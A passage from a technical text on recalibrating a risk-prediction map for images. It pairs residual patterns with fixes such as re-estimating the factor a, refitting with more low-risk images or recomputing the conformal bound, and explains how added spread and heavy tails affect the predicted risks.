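|---|---|
| Centred on zero with the same spread | Keep the map |
| Shifted equally in all three groups | Re-estimate the factor a and keep the slope c |
| Shifted more at low predicted risks | Refit the whole map with more low-risk images |
| Centred on zero but more spread out | Recompute the correction for the mean and the conformal bound |
| Mostly small, with a few very large | Look for failure regions that the cheap estimate misses |

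Re-estimating only the factor a takes few references, since 20 images determine it to within about 25% when s = 1. An increase in the spread s is easy to overlook because the predictions are still right for the median image. But if s rises from 1 to 1.5 and the residuals are normal, the mean risk at each q almost doubles. If a few residuals are very large, more simulation is needed before any refitting, because a new line through all the points would raise every prediction slightly and still be too low for the images with the undetected failures.
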